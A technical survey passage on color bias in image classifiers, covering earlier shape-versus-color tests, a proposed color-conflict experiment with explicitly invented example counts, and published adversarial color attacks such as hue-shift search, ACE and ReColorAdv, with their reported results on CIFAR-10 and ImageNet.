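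Neither test treats color as a separate cue. REFINED-BIAS includes strawberry among its texture categories, but strawberry is also clearly a color-diagnostic class.

### Earlier comparisons of color and shape

Research on shape bias compared shape with color before it compared shape with texture. Psychologists had shown children an object with an invented name and asked which of two other objects had the same name, one that matched it in shape or one that matched it in another respect, such as color. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave a version of this test to Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each test item consisted of a probe image, a shape match in a different color and a color match with a different shape. They compared the images' features in the network's last layer and gave the probe the label of whichever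 match was closer.

On 50 such triples from a psychology laboratory, the probe was closer to the shape match in 68% of cases. On 30 triples that Ritter and colleagues assembled from the web, the figure was 97%. The only alternative was the color match, which was closer in the remaining 32% and 3% of cases.

These results suggest a modest color bias, but the images limit what we can conclude from them. One web triple has a silver tuning fork as the probe, a silver guitar capo as the color match and a black tuning fork as the shape match. Silver and black differ in brightness rather than hue, and two tuning forks share much more than an outline. The test also compares the network's internal features, not the classes it predicts. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) adds that networks may have appeared to prefer shape because color was the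 only alternative in such tests.

Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies had nearly identical accuracy, but their shape bias on the laboratory triples varied, averaging 62.8% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If two architectures vary this much, a difference of less than about 14 points between one copy of each could easily be due to the starting weights. Early in training, the copies' shape bias averaged 44.8%, a slight bias toward color.

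Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) wanted a test with more images. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, they turned whole datasets into photographic negatives by replacing every pixel value X with 1 − X. A small convolutional network trained on normal CIFAR-10 images scored 79.7% on normal test images and 38.7% on negatives. When they added negatives to the training set, it scored about 78% on both.

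Hosseini and colleagues then trained a third network to label each negative image as the next class in the list, so that a normal car is a "car" but a negative car is a "bird". It still reached 75.4% accuracy on normal images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore does not reliably predict how a network will classify recolored ones. They describe this network as giving more weight to color, although it also needs shape to determine which class comes next.

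Negatives are a poor test of color alone because they also reverse light and dark. The weights in the luminance formula add up to 1, so a negative changes every pixel's luminance from Y to 1 − Y. When Hosseini and colleagues ran the same experiment on handwritten digits, which have no hue, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 28.3%.

### Separate encoders for shape, texture and color

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, separated the three cues instead of combining conflicting cues in one image. They cut the object out of each photograph and made one image for each cue. The shape image is an estimated depth map of the object, and the texture image consists of four grayscale patches from its surface. They made the color image by phase scrambling, which splits the picture into waves of different widths and directions and shifts each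 wave at random. They then trained a separate ResNet-18 on each kind of image.

For the test, they selected three groups of ImageNet classes that they expected to depend mainly on shape, texture or color. They also showed the reduced images to 109 people, with two ordinary photographs of each class for reference. The table gives percent accuracy from the shape, texture and color images, in that order.

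| Classes chosen for | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (12 classes) | 90 / 84 / 71 | 90.0 / 49.0 / 16.8 |
| Texture (14 classes) | 64 / 81 / 65 | 33.1 / 40.0 / 11.1 |
| Color (17 classes) | 70 / 73 / 82 | 32.3 / 19.7 / 46.5 |

In each group, the expected cue gave the highest accuracy for both networks and people. People identified nearly half of the scrambled color images in the color group, where guessing would give about 6%. People can therefore recognize some classes from color with almost no shape, which a color-bias test requires.

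The color images probably contain more than color. Phase scrambling preserves the strength of every wave, and therefore the balance of coarse and fine detail, which is information about texture. It does not preserve the exact distribution of pixel colors, although Ge and colleagues say that it does. On classes chosen for their shape, the color network scored 71% and people scored 17%. Leftover texture may explain part of that gap, but the network also had about 800 training images per class, while people had two examples.

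Ge and colleagues' method shows how informative each cue is for a network built to use it. An ordinary classifier receives all the cues together and may weigh them differently. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on images of simple artificial shapes in which several cues were equally predictive. When tested on images in which those cues disagreed, the networks classified by color almost every time. Hermann and Lampinen had found that color was the easiest feature to decode from networks' internal representations, and this experiment shows a matching preference in the networks' outputs. But color was a perfect predictor in the training images, and it is not in photographs.

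### A color version of the conflict test

The texture experiment and the criticisms of it suggest how to test for color bias in networks already trained on photographs. The experiment below is only a proposal, and all its counts are invented.

The experimenter first chooses classes that each have a typical color, which Tanaka and Presnell's feature-listing test can establish. Ge and colleagues' color group offers further candidates. The classes should also differ in color. If strawberries and fire engines are both on the list, a red banana has two possible color answers and only one shape answer, so even a classifier that guesses would choose color more often than shape. Allowing only one class per color avoids this but limits the test to perhaps eight or ten classes.

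Some color changes leave the correct label in doubt, as with the green lemon. A green school bus is still clearly a bus, but its shape is so unlike a cucumber's that few networks may confuse the two. The test should include both pairs with similar shapes and pairs with very different shapes, with separate results for each.

The next step is to give the object the colors of another class without changing its luminance. Shifting hue in HSV would not do this, since it can turn light areas dark. Instead, the experimenter can describe each pixel by its luminance Y and two color coordinates:

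u = R − Y, v = B − Y

Both are 0 for gray. To transfer the colors of a donor object, the experimenter keeps Y and replaces u with

u′ = m_donor + (s_donor / s_object) · (u − m_object)

where m is the average of u over an object's pixels and s is its standard deviation. The same formula applies to v. The new red and blue values are Y + u′ and Y + v′, and green follows from the luminance formula.

Suppose a school bus is a uniform yellow, (1, 0.7, 0.1), with luminance 0.72, and a cucumber is a uniform green, (0.3, 0.6, 0.2), with luminance 0.46. With uniform colors, the transfer adds the cucumber's color coordinates to the luminance of the bus. The bus becomes (0.56, 0.86, 0.46), a lighter green than the cucumber, and its luminance is still 0.72.

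The green and yellow versions of the bus give the same image when converted to grayscale. Fixing luminance is useful mainly because, if a network's answer changes between the two versions, the pattern of light and dark can't be the cause. People viewing the two versions on a screen would see only an approximate match in brightness, because the formula uses stored pixel values.

Some transfers produce colors that a screen cannot display. For example, a banana with luminance 0.8 cannot take on the full red of a strawberry with RGB values (0.8, 0.1, 0.15), because its red value would exceed 1. Reducing both color coordinates by the same factor until the color fits leaves about 41% of their strength and produces pink, (1, 0.71, 0.73), which is a weak cue for "strawberry". Donor and object should therefore have similar luminance, which rules out many pairs.

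The recoloring should stop at the edge of the object, since background texture strongly affected the earlier results. But an unchanged background can still be a clue to the original class, as a road is for a bus. Placing every object on the same plain gray background would remove that clue, but the pictures would look less natural.

A recolored object still shows its texture in its pattern of light and dark. For example, a recolored strawberry still has visible seeds. Color therefore competes with shape and grayscale texture together, and "shape answer" is shorthand for an answer that matches the original class.

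### Checks and controls

Kim and colleagues' objections also apply to color, so each cue must be enough to identify its class on its own. The gray image tests this for shape. For color, the experimenter can shuffle the donor object's pixels within a plain disk. Unlike phase scrambling, this preserves the exact distribution of colors and destroys the texture. If people or networks can't identify the class from the disk, there is little reason to expect them to classify a conflict image by that color.

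The cues will seldom be equally strong. People would probably recognize nearly every gray photograph of an everyday object, but in Ge and colleagues' experiment they identified fewer than half of the color-only images. One solution is to vary the strength of the new color by multiplying u′ and v′ by a factor between 0 and 1, which fades it toward gray without affecting luminance. The experimenter can then report how color bias grows with color strength instead of relying on one arbitrary setting.

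If the experimenter uses networks to choose clear images, they should not be the networks under test.

Every conflict image needs two controls. The first is a gray version of the image, which shows errors that the new color didn't cause. If a network classifies a gray banana as a cucumber, classifying a green banana the same way is not evidence that it relied on color. The second control recolors the object using a different photograph of its own class, such as one school bus recolored with the yellow of another. This uses the same processing without creating a conflict, so any loss of accuracy comes from the processing or from ordinary variation within the class.

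People should see the same images as the networks, for a brief, fixed time. They should choose from written names, because silhouette icons could favor shape and colored icons could favor color. Each person should see only one version of each photograph, because someone who has seen the yellow version of a bus may recognize the green one from memory. The experimenter would also have to screen participants for color blindness.

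The human answers also help to identify over-reliance, as when nearly everyone says "school bus" for the green bus and the network says "cucumber".

### Calculating color bias

The measure follows the one for texture:

color bias = N_color / (N_color + N_shape)

Here N_color counts answers that match the donor's class and N_shape counts answers that match the original class. A second figure, coverage, is the share of all images that receive either answer:

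coverage = (N_color + N_shape) / N

Suppose network A classifies 1,000 conflict images and gives 180 color answers, 420 shape answers and 400 answers that match neither. Its color bias is 180/600, or 30%, and its coverage is 600/1,000, or 60%. The table compares it with three other invented cases.

| Network | Color answers | Shape answers | Neither | Color bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
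| A | 180 | 420 | 400 | 30% | 60% |
| B | 20 | 60 | 920 | 25% | 8% |
| C | 200 | 600 | 200 | 25% | 80% |
| Random choice among 16 classes | 62.5 | 62.5 | 875 | 50% | 12.5% |

B hardly recognizes the images, even though, judged by the ratio alone, it is slightly less color-biased than A and exactly as biased as C. Only 80 of B's answers match one of the cues. If it chooses among 16 classes, random guessing would produce 125.

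B's ratio is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, based on 80 usable answers, runs from about 17% to 36%, while A's, based on 600, runs from about 26% to 34%. We therefore can't conclude from these data that B has the lower bias.

A larger test would narrow these intervals, but the color biases of A and B would still be computed on different images. Suppose A also chose color or shape on all 80 images where B did, with 12 color answers and 68 shape answers. On those images, A's color bias is 15% and B's is 25%, the reverse of their overall order. A's higher overall figure would then come from images that B could not classify by either cue.

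A fair comparison should therefore give all three counts, the coverage, and the bias on images that both networks classified by one cue or the other. Accuracy on the gray images and the color disks would help explain low coverage. If B does badly on both, it may be a poor classifier of such pictures. If it does well on both but fails when the cues disagree, the conflict is causing the errors.

Kim and colleagues' ranks can supply information that these counts leave out. If a network ranks "school bus" second and "cucumber" fifth for the green bus, its first answer matches neither cue, but the reciprocal ranks are 0.5 for shape and 0.2 for color. Averaging the reciprocal ranks over all the images and comparing them with those for the gray versions would show whether the new color moves the donor's class up the list, even when that class doesn't reach the top.

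## The hue-shift attack of 2018

A color-bias test fixes the new color in advance and counts how often a classifier's prediction follows it. An attacker can instead try many colors and keep the first one that causes an error. Hosseini and Poovendran built such an attack with a short random search. It needs only the class the classifier outputs for each image, not access to the classifier's weights.

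### One shift for the whole picture

The search looks for an image x* that has the same HSV value as the original x at every pixel but receives a different class. Giving every pixel its own random hue would meet this condition, but it would cover the picture in visible noise. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore add the same two numbers to all the pixels, δ_H to the hue and δ_S to the saturation. With hue on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of in degrees, the new image is

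H* = (H + δ_H) mod 1

S* = S + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1

V* = V

Hue wraps around because the color wheel is a circle, so a hue of 0.9 shifted by 0.3 becomes 0.2. Saturation is capped at 1, so 0.8 shifted by 0.4 becomes 1. Large saturation shifts make a picture gray or garish, so the stated aim is to fool the classifier with the smallest possible |δ_S|, while the hue shift has no limit.

The algorithm takes a classifier F, an image x and a maximum number of trials N, which was 1,000 in the experiments. It runs as follows:

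1. Split x into hue, saturation and value, and make a copy, x*.
2. Set the trial counter i to 0.
3. Draw δ_H at random between 0 and 1, with every hue shift equally likely.
4. Draw δ_S at random between −i/N and i/N.
5. Compute the hue and saturation of x* from those of the original image, using the formulas above. Value stays as it was.
6. Classify x*. If F(x*) differs from F(x), return x* and stop.
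7. Otherwise add 1 to i and go back to step 3. After N failures, return nothing.

In the first trial, i is 0, so only the hue changes. By trial 101 the saturation shift can reach 0.1 in either direction, and by the last trial it can reach almost 1. This schedule favors small saturation shifts but doesn't guarantee the smallest, because the search stops at its first success. That might come in trial 501 with a shift of 0.4, even if another hue would have worked with a shift of 0.05.

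Adding to the saturation also tints pixels that had no color. Software usually gives gray and white pixels a hue of 0, so after a hue shift of one third and a saturation shift of 0.3, pure white becomes (0.7, 1, 0.7), a pale green. Snow, clouds and white walls take on the same tint. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test that instead multiplies saturation by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9, which leaves gray pixels gray.

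An attacker who has the classifier's weights can search more efficiently. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) describes a version that starts from a random shift and uses gradient descent to adjust it in the direction that increases the classifier's error. But random search also covers the possibilities well, because there are only two numbers to choose. Suppose that hue shifts in 1% of the color wheel fool the classifier on a given image, at any saturation. The chance that 1,000 random hues all miss that range is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

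### Results on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked three networks on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The first was an ordinary VGG16, and the second was a well-known network adversarially trained against small pixel changes. The third was a VGG16 they trained on both original images and images with randomly shifted colors.

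| Network | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy after the attack | Attack success on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90% |
| VGG16 trained on shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23% |

The last column gives the attack's success rate, calculated as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes. This calculation is needed because accuracy after the attack also counts images that the network got wrong from the start as failures. For VGG16, the success rate is 1 − 5.7/93.6, or about 94%. The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of 8.6% instead of 8.4% for the adversarially trained network, but the success rate would still round to 90%.

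More than 14% of images fooled VGG16 on the first trial, with a single random hue shift and no change in saturation.

In a harder, targeted version of the attack, the attacker must make the network predict one particular wrong class. This succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on images that VGG16 had classified correctly. Each image has nine wrong classes, so on average recoloring could produce about three of them.

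The third network was trained on images with new random color shifts in every round. Hue could shift by any amount around the wheel and saturation by up to 1 in either direction, which covers every shift the attack can make. This training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.7 points and reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 23%. Hosseini and Poovendran caution that the network may only have adapted to this kind of change, and that other attacks that preserve the object would probably still fool it.

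### One random recoloring and the worst of 1,000

Most of the hue tests on ImageNet photographs measured average accuracy over fixed shifts, whereas the attack checks whether any of up to 1,000 shifts causes an error. The two measures can give very different results for the same classifier.

Suppose someone recolors 100 images in ten ways, and a classifier makes ten errors with each color. The average error rate is 10%, regardless of which images fail. An attacker who can choose the color for each image succeeds on only ten images if the same ten fail every time, but on all 100 if each color causes the classifier to fail on a different ten.

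The number of trials matters too. If a fraction p of all shifts changes the answer on some image, the chance that N independent trials find one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that a single trial fools the classifier, is 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 trials succeeds is 99.3%. A classifier could therefore correctly classify 99.5% of the recolored versions of every picture and still have almost no accuracy left after the attack.

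For VGG16, the 14% from the first trial estimates how often a random hue shift changes the network's answer, while the 94% is the share of images for which the search can find at least one color change that does so. If every image were vulnerable to 14% of shifts, 19 trials would be enough to reach 94%. This is only an illustration, because real images vary and later trials also change saturation, but it shows that the attack can reach a 94% success rate against a network that ignores most hue shifts.

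The relevant figure depends on the threat. A camera with a faulty color setting doesn't search for colors that fool the classifier, so the average is the better estimate of the harm it would do. Someone editing a picture to evade a filter can keep trying, so the average is far too optimistic in that case. Success rates also aren't comparable between attacks with different numbers of trials.

### From attack success to color bias

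Hosseini and Poovendran reason that people name objects by shape rather than color, so a classifier should also recognize an object in new colors. Their attack shows that VGG16 often doesn't. The attack measures worst-case sensitivity to color, which doesn't by itself establish color bias or over-reliance on color.

The attack can change luminance as well as color, because luminance can vary even when HSV value stays fixed. Hosseini and Poovendran did not test the networks on gray versions of the recolored images, a control that would show whether the luminance changes alone are enough to cause errors.

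Any change in the model's answer counts as a success, whether or not the new class goes with the new color. The targeted attack shows that recoloring can push an image into several chosen classes, but Hosseini and Poovendran don't break the results down by color and class, so we can't use their figures to separate color bias from general confusion.

Some of that confusion may come from pictures that look strange. The attack is supposed to produce smooth, natural-looking images, but its creators judged this from samples and did not test it on viewers. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) showed people images from a later run of the attack. The average rating was −1.06 on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real), compared with 0.92 for untouched photographs. These ratings don't establish whether the original label is still correct, since an image can look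 edited and still clearly show a frog. They do mean that the attack's images are unlike those the network was trained on.

Whether a hue shift preserves an image's correct label depends on the classes. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is defined by color, but the images are only 32 pixels wide, so color may help to identify a blurred animal whose outline is unclear. In other tasks, the correct answer depends on color. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a method for training robots, including on one such task. The method varies the brightness, contrast, sharpness and saturation of training images widely but leaves hue unchanged, since training the robots to ignore hue would have defeated the purpose of that task. Without an attack, robots trained with this method never grasped an object of the wrong color.

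For CIFAR-10, the best evidence of over-reliance on color comes from the network trained on shifted images. It still classified 69.1% of the test images correctly after up to 1,000 shifts each, compared with 5.7% for ordinary VGG16. The attack therefore fooled the ordinary network but not the retrained one on at least 63% of the test images. The recolored images must usually have contained enough information for the right answer, and a network of the same design could learn to use it. Most of VGG16's errors were avoidable, whatever mixture of hue, brightness and unfamiliarity caused them.

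### Why robustness to small pixel changes does not help

The adversarially trained network had learned to withstand tiny changes to every pixel, but the attack fooled it almost as often as it fooled VGG16. The simplest explanation is that hue shifts can change pixels much more. For example, half a turn of the color wheel changes a dull red, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), to (0.4, 0.8, 0.8). This moves every channel by 102 steps on the 0–255 scale, far beyond the usual limit of 8.

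Small hue shifts do fall within that limit. Shifting the hue of this red by 60 degrees changes one channel by 102 steps and leaves the other two unchanged, so training with the usual limit of 8 steps covers shifts of up to almost 5 degrees in either direction. The attack can use shifts of up to 180 degrees.

The changes also differ in their layout. An attack on individual pixels can push neighboring pixels in opposite directions, which produces fine-grained noise. A hue shift moves all pixels of the same color in the same way, so large areas change together. Kihara and colleagues say this is why hue rotation lies outside the threat model of ordinary adversarial training. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, found the same contrast when they split the changes into fine and coarse patterns. Pixel attacks were concentrated in the fine patterns, while ACE, a color attack different from the hue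 shift, was concentrated in the coarse ones.

Training against both kinds of change might seem the obvious answer, but Xie and colleagues argue that the two goals can conflict. Their argument concerns the gradient g, a list of numbers that describes how fast the classifier's error grows as each pixel value changes. For very small changes:

- The worst pixel change of size ε raises the error by about ε times the length of g.
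- The worst color change of size η raises it by about η times the length of the part of g that lies along color directions.

The gradient g can't shrink to zero, because the classifier has to respond to the differences between classes. Let u be one such difference, and suppose the classifier's response to it must be at least C. Without restrictions on its direction, g must have length at least C/|u|. If g must have no color component, the minimum length becomes C/(|u| sin θ), where θ is the angle between u and the color directions. At 30 degrees, this is twice the unrestricted minimum, and the effect of the worst small pixel change also doubles.

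This version uses ordinary distance, while Xie and colleagues work with a more general family of distances. The conflict arises only if color helps to separate the classes. If u had no color component, θ would be 90 degrees and the model could ignore color without losing anything. The analysis also covers only very small changes, so it explains the difficulty of combined training more directly than the success of a half turn of hue.

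Their experiments on CIFAR-100 show a similar tension. A network trained with one method for combining several kinds of robustness kept 25.5% accuracy under a pixel attack but only 2.9% under ACE. Another method gave 4.7% under the pixel attack and 30.3% under ACE. Xie and colleagues' own method, which predicts the kind of attack used on an image and processes the image accordingly, reached 13.6% and 37.4%. This is a better balance, but its accuracy under the pixel attack is still well below the first network's.

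### Larger images and later networks

Fazlija and colleagues reran the 2018 attack on ImageNet photographs, again with 1,000 trials per image. They targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 4 steps. The attack succeeded on 14.2% of 2,966 images, compared with about 90% for the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.

The choice of images probably explains much of this gap. Fazlija and colleagues started with the pictures in each class that the target network classified correctly with the highest confidence, then removed any with visible editing and kept about three per class. They also required each picture to show only one ImageNet object. These choices suit a study of how people see the attacked images, but they exclude pictures for which a small change would alter the network's prediction. The number of classes can't explain the gap, since a network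 with 1,000 classes has more possible wrong answers than one with ten. Larger pictures may also help the network by showing shape and texture more clearly.

Average-case results from 2026 support the explanation based on selection. Kihara and colleagues rotated the hue of the whole ImageNet validation set in steps of 36 degrees and tested several ResNet-34 networks. The accuracies below exclude the unrotated images, which Kihara and colleagues include in two of the three averages.

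| ResNet-34 | Natural colors | Average over nine rotations | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.9% | 60.5% | 82% |
| Longer training with more varied images | 75.9% | 64.0% | 84% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 48.9% | 74% |

The adversarially trained network lost 26% of its accuracy at an average rotation. An attacker who could choose among the nine rotations would therefore succeed on at least 26% of the images the network had classified correctly, and probably on many more, since different rotations can cause errors on different images. Even 26% is almost twice the success rate that Fazlija and colleagues found with 1,000 trials. The networks differ, but the lower rate is most likely due to an unusually easy set of images. For the network with ordinary training, the same reasoning gives a success rate of at least 18%. All these figures come from older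 architectures, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which both date from 2015.

The recolored images that succeeded in the ImageNet rerun seldom fooled other networks. Fazlija and colleagues showed them to an ordinary ResNet-50 and three vision transformers, which classified between 93% and 96% of them correctly, compared with about 99% of the original photographs. About 92% of the recolored images fooled none of the four. Most of the images were therefore still classifiable, and the search had found a weakness of one network rather than removing the information needed to identify the class. The other networks may still be vulnerable, because nobody searched for the shifts that would fool them.

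The training data also affect the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested hue changes on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They caused less trouble than changes in brightness or contrast, because the numbers and their backgrounds already come in many colors. A network trained on such pictures is unlikely to associate a digit with a hue, much like the VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran trained on randomly shifted images.

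## Attacks that limit how far each color may move

In the hue-shift attack, the attacker chooses two numbers for a whole picture and can move hue anywhere on the color wheel. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, object that this can produce green skies and purple grass. They and others have built attacks that keep each color closer to the original but give the attacker more numbers to choose, from a few hundred for a color filter to a quarter of a million for a separate change at every pixel. The extra freedom makes errors easier to find, but those errors are weaker evidence that a classifier depends on color.

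### Films, channel mixing and adjustable filters

A simple attack of this kind covers the picture with a translucent colored film. In *Adversarial Color Film* (2022), the attacker chooses the film's red, green and blue components and its intensity. A more intense film causes more errors but is easier to notice. The paper's test of 27 film colors appears to be the same as Hu and Shi's overlay test, and both give the same accuracy for ResNet-50 under magenta.

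Replacing each color channel with a weighted sum of the original red, green and blue channels takes nine weights. Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020) proposed an attack of this kind in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, which De and Pedersen cite as a threat to VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. A channel swap is the special case where each new channel copies a different original one.

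Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE) imitates the color curves in photo-editing software, which assign a new value to every old value of a channel. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces, and the attacker chooses how much the curve rises over each piece. For an old value x in piece k, the new value is

F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) θₖ

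where θᵢ is the rise over piece i. The rises can't be negative and must add up to 1. If all of them equal 1/K, the image stays the same. With K = 4 and rises of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an old value of 0.6 lies in the third piece and becomes 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42.

The attacker needs the classifier's weights to calculate how each rise affects the error. The attack adjusts all the rises slightly and repeats this up to 500 times to minimize

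m + λ Σ (θᵢ − 1/K)²

Here m is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so it is negative when the classifier errs. The second term pulls the curve back toward the original colors. With λ = 0 the colors can look unrealistic, so Zhao and colleagues set λ to 5. They use 64 pieces for each of the three channels, or 192 numbers in total.

On 1,000 photographs labeled with ImageNet classes, ACE succeeded against ResNet-50 98.3% of the time and against Inception-V3, another convolutional network, 93.2% of the time. A random search over the same filter's settings did worse. Adding pieces to the curve helped ACE but hurt the random search, because successful settings became harder to find by chance.

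Color-filtered images made to fool Inception-V3 also fooled ResNet-50 16.4% of the time, compared with 5.0% for images from a pixel attack limited to 2 steps. This suggests that color filters exploit a weakness that networks share, but the filter also made much larger changes. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) later compared a revised filter with a pixel attack of up to 16 steps. The two fooled ResNet-50 almost equally often, 35.8% and 34.5% of the time.

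The revised filter replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, which by default prevents any piece of the curve from being more than 16 times as steep as another. Zhao and colleagues also guided the filter toward popular Instagram styles. Applying one style by itself lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2%, while the attack guided toward that style lowered it to 8.7%. As with hue shifts, a typical recoloring lowers accuracy far less than one chosen to cause an error.

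Color curves change lightness too, so their success doesn't prove that a classifier depends on color. *ALA* (2022) describes a filter that changes only lightness. Its basic version was about 10% less successful than other attacks that use the classifier's weights and make visible changes. Changing lightness alone may therefore achieve much of what a color filter does.

### ReColorAdv: one function for every color

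ACE treats the three channels separately. If it changes the red component of an orange, it makes the same change to every pixel with that amount of red, including white and purple ones. ReColorAdv, the attack that Laidlaw and Feizi propose, can move orange without moving white. It uses a single function f that takes a whole color and returns a new one:

(c₁, c₂, c₃) → f(c₁, c₂, c₃)

ReColorAdv applies the same f everywhere, unlike a pixel attack, so pixels that match in color before the attack still match afterwards. A plain red door may become slightly lighter, but not speckled. This uniformity lets the attack make larger changes before people notice.

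The attack can't choose a new value for every possible color, so it stores f only at the points of a regular grid in color space. In RGB, the grid has 25 points along each axis, or 15,625 in all. The attack chooses a new color for each point and maps any other color to a weighted average of the new colors at the eight surrounding grid points, a method called trilinear interpolation. If a color lies a quarter of the way along each side of its grid cell, the nearest corner has a weight of 0.75³, or about 0.42, and the farthest 0.25³, or about 0.02.

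Two constraints keep the new colors close to the old ones. The first limits how far each color can move along each axis:

|f(c)ᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3

In RGB, Laidlaw and Feizi set each ε to 0.1, which is about 25 steps and three times the usual limit for pixel attacks. They mostly use the perceptual color space CIELUV, where they rescale the axes to run from 0 to 1 and set each ε to 0.06. By their scaling formula, this allows a change of 6 units in lightness and 12 on each color axis, although the paper gives 3 for the color axes.

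The second constraint makes similar colors move in similar ways. The attack adds up the differences between the movements of neighboring grid points:

L_smooth = Σⱼ Σₖ ‖(f(gⱼ) − gⱼ) − (f(gₖ) − gₖ)‖

where k runs over the neighbors of grid point gⱼ. The sum is 0 if every color moves by the same amount, and large if green becomes lighter while yellow-green becomes darker. The smoothness term is a penalty and not a strict limit, so the attack can accept some unevenness if that helps to fool the classifier.

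The attack minimizes max(m, 0) + 0.05 L_smooth, where m is again the correct class's lead over the best wrong class. (The paper prints the difference in m with the opposite sign, which would reward correct answers.) Each round has four steps:

1. Apply f to every pixel and classify the result.
2. Calculate how a small change to each number in the grid would affect the quantity to be minimized.
3. Move all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it.
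4. Pull any color that has moved too far back to its limit.

After 300 rounds, the attack returns the image from the round with the lowest result.

In RGB, the attack left bright green patches on one example image, while the CIELUV version looked more natural. The CIELUV attack also reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 5.9% for RGB. The CIELUV grid has 32 points along each color axis but only 16 along the lightness axis. With a finer lightness grid, the attack sometimes made the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

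### Accuracy under ReColorAdv, alone and combined

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked several versions of ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. They combined ReColorAdv with a pixel attack limited to 8 steps and with StAdv, a spatial attack that moves parts of the image slightly. For adversarial training, they used equal numbers of original and attacked images. They also tested a network trained with TRADES, which keeps outputs stable under small pixel changes. The table gives percent accuracy.

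| Network | No attack | ReColorAdv | Pixel attack | ReColorAdv and pixel | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained against ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Trained against the pixel attack | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Trained against both together | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Trained against all three together | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
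| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |
| Ordinary training, gray input | 88.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained against ReColorAdv, gray input | 85.8 | 38.9 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Combining two attacks can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. Suppose a gray picture has two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.8. One attack can change each pixel by up to 0.03, and the other can multiply the whole picture by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 and then adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives 0.48 and 0.72. The first attack can't do this because the second pixel has moved by 0.08. The second can't either, because the two pixels would need different factors. Laidlaw and Feizi prove this result in general for any gray picture that is not too dark.

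The TRADES network shows the same effect in practice. It withstood ReColorAdv on 59.2% of the test images and the pixel attack on 53.6%. Both groups come from the 84.4% that it originally classified correctly, so they share at least 59.2 + 53.6 − 84.4 = 28.4% of the test images. The network withstood the combined attack on only 22.0%, so on at least 6.4% of the images it withstood each attack separately but not the two together.

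Training a network against ReColorAdv and pixel changes together still left it vulnerable to the combined attack. Laidlaw and Feizi used only 100 rounds per attack during training, and the trained network kept 14.9% accuracy against a 100-round combined attack but only 5.2% against a 300-round one. Training against a short attack can therefore make a network seem safer than it is.

The two networks with gray input convert every image to grayscale before classifying it, so they can't use hue or saturation. ReColorAdv still reduced the ordinary one's accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%, because it can make one color lighter and another darker, which changes the gray image the network receives. A low score under ReColorAdv is therefore not evidence that a network depends on color, since a network that can't depend on color scores almost as low.

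ReColorAdv may also use color changes to fool a network that classifies color images. But when Zhao and colleagues compared color attacks, they found that ReColorAdv's images were the most likely to remain adversarial after conversion to grayscale. They suggest that the attack relies more on brightness than on color.

### Moving color while keeping luminance

Spatial chroma-shift avoids this problem by leaving luminance unchanged. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, split an image into a luminance channel, Y, and two color channels, U and V. For each pixel (i, j), the attack chooses a displacement (Δi, Δj) and takes the color from that distance away:

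Y′(i, j) = Y(i, j)

U′(i, j) = U(i + Δi, j + Δj)

V′(i, j) = V(i + Δi, j + Δj)

If the new position falls between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the colors of the four nearest pixels. For a displacement of half a pixel to the right, for example, it averages the colors of two neighbors. The result looks like a slightly misaligned color print, with sharp outlines that the colors don't quite line up with. A stricter version keeps every displacement below one pixel along each axis.

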